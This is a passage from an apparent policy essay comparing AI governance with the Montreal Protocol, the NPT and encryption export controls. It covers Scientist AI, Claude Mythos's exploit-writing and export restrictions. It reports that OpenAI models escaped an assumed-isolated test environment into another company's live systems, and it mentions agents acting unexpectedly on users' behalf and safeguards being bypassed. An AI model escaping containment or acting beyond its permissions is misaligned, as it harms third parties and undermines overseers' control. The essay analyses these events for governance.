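Several recent works cite the Montreal Protocol, mostly for lessons about diplomacy. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes part of the protocol's success to its clearly defined scope and suggests that governments' AI summits should concentrate on advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists agreement among scientists, identifiable alternatives and financial help for poorer countries as the conditions that made the protocol work. It predicts that AI will be harder to govern because development is faster and more competitive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares CFCs with the environmental harm from data centres. That comparison fits well because emissions are an unwanted side effect of AI, but it has little to do with AI's capabilities.

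None of these works names a safer kind of AI that could replace today's systems as HFC-134a replaced CFC-12, but Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and colleagues proposed one in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but would not pursue goals or act in the world. The argument for such a design is that customers want correct answers and working code, and hardly anyone wants a system that pursues its own aims. The history of CFCs also suggests that governments needn't wait until the replacement is ready, because most of the work on new refrigerants came after companies began to expect binding limits.

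The main question here is whether a system that does not act by itself can do the jobs people want at a tolerable cost. An adviser that never acts would be enough for many scientific questions. But companies increasingly sell agents, and customers pay for their ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on users' behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises users to set explicit limits.

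In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had believed the environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment. If they are right, better barriers would have prevented the harm at little cost, which supports the CFC argument. But the models got out by using the skill the test was meant to measure, which was finding their way through a computer system.

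Regulators would also need a way to tell which designs are safer. Chemists could calculate an ozone-depletion potential for each gas, and governments based their limits on it. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI. Training computation is easy to measure, but regulators could not use it to distinguish a Scientist AI from an agent of the same size.

### A present case: Claude Mythos

In software security, a safer design is hard to imagine. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and attackers look for the same flaws to break in. A company could try to build a model that finds flaws but refuses to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. That would help somewhat, but defenders also write exploits to show which flaws are serious, and attackers can use a published repair to find where the flaw was.

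On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the company gave a few major technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

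Outsiders disagreed about how large the advance was. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 assessment of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. It left unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice, because Glasswing's partners had reported many more flaws but were also spending much more on the search.

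Epoch AI's finding counts against the claim that Mythos mainly helps defenders, because the clearest gain is in the skill that attackers need most. It also suggests that the head start was short, since other developers would match Mythos in about seven months if they kept to the trend. Defenders can use that time only if they repair flaws as fast as the models find them, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that many organisations cannot.

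Anthropic's own restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable or Mythos to any foreign person, reportedly because someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

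Glasswing most resembles the peaceful nuclear explosions promised in Article V of the NPT, where customers would get the service but not the device. Anthropic likewise kept the weights and let its partners use the model. But the model can produce exploits, which are weapons in a way that a harbour dug by a nuclear explosion is not, so Anthropic also had to choose customers it trusted. American officials did much the same in the 1990s when they let banks have strong encryption. Fable is closer to Netscape's 40-bit browser, since both were available to everyone with their most sensitive function weakened.

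The June order was an ordinary export control, although legal commentators said it was the first the government had enforced against access to a running model. It also raised a familiar concern about relying on another country's technology. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own system.

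### Is it worth arguing from analogy?

Critics say that AI differs too much from these technologies for any of them to be a useful guide. They argue that broad limits on AI would cost far more than limits on bombs, because AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy and a bomb is a single kind of weapon. They also note that private companies lead AI development, while governments owned the early nuclear industry. This second objection is weaker for CFCs and encryption software, which private companies also made.

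A more general difficulty is that the precedents developed slowly. Governments took 13 years to go from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and 25 years to go from Hiroshima to a working NPT. The Commerce Department imposed its restrictions on Fable and largely lifted them within 19 days.

The most serious objection to these precedents is that AI systems can act on their own. Zaidi and Dafoe note that bombs and power stations are not intelligent systems that adapt, so they expect AI accidents to be harder to manage. A stolen centrifuge does nothing until someone operates it, whereas OpenAI's models got into another company's systems on their own. Pathogens are the nearest precedent because they spread and evolve without help, but they do not plan.

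Hatz replies that a precedent can warn people or suggest options even when the technologies differ, and that finding out why an old policy would fail for AI is itself useful. This is a good answer to people who would ignore history, and it fits the more careful uses of these cases. For example, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a proposed treaty, the speaker cites the NPT and the Montreal Protocol to show that governments have done somewhat similar things before, but tells the audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or sure to work.

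The reply does not cover predictions, which depend on the old and new cases being alike in the relevant respect. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the IAEA's record of catching violations as support for a system that would monitor chips. They overrate that record, since IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. Enrichment also leaves traces that inspectors can find, whereas chips are not radioactive. A very large data centre is easy to find by its size and power supply, but the 5,000 smuggled chips would need only about 7 megawatts, no more than a large factory.
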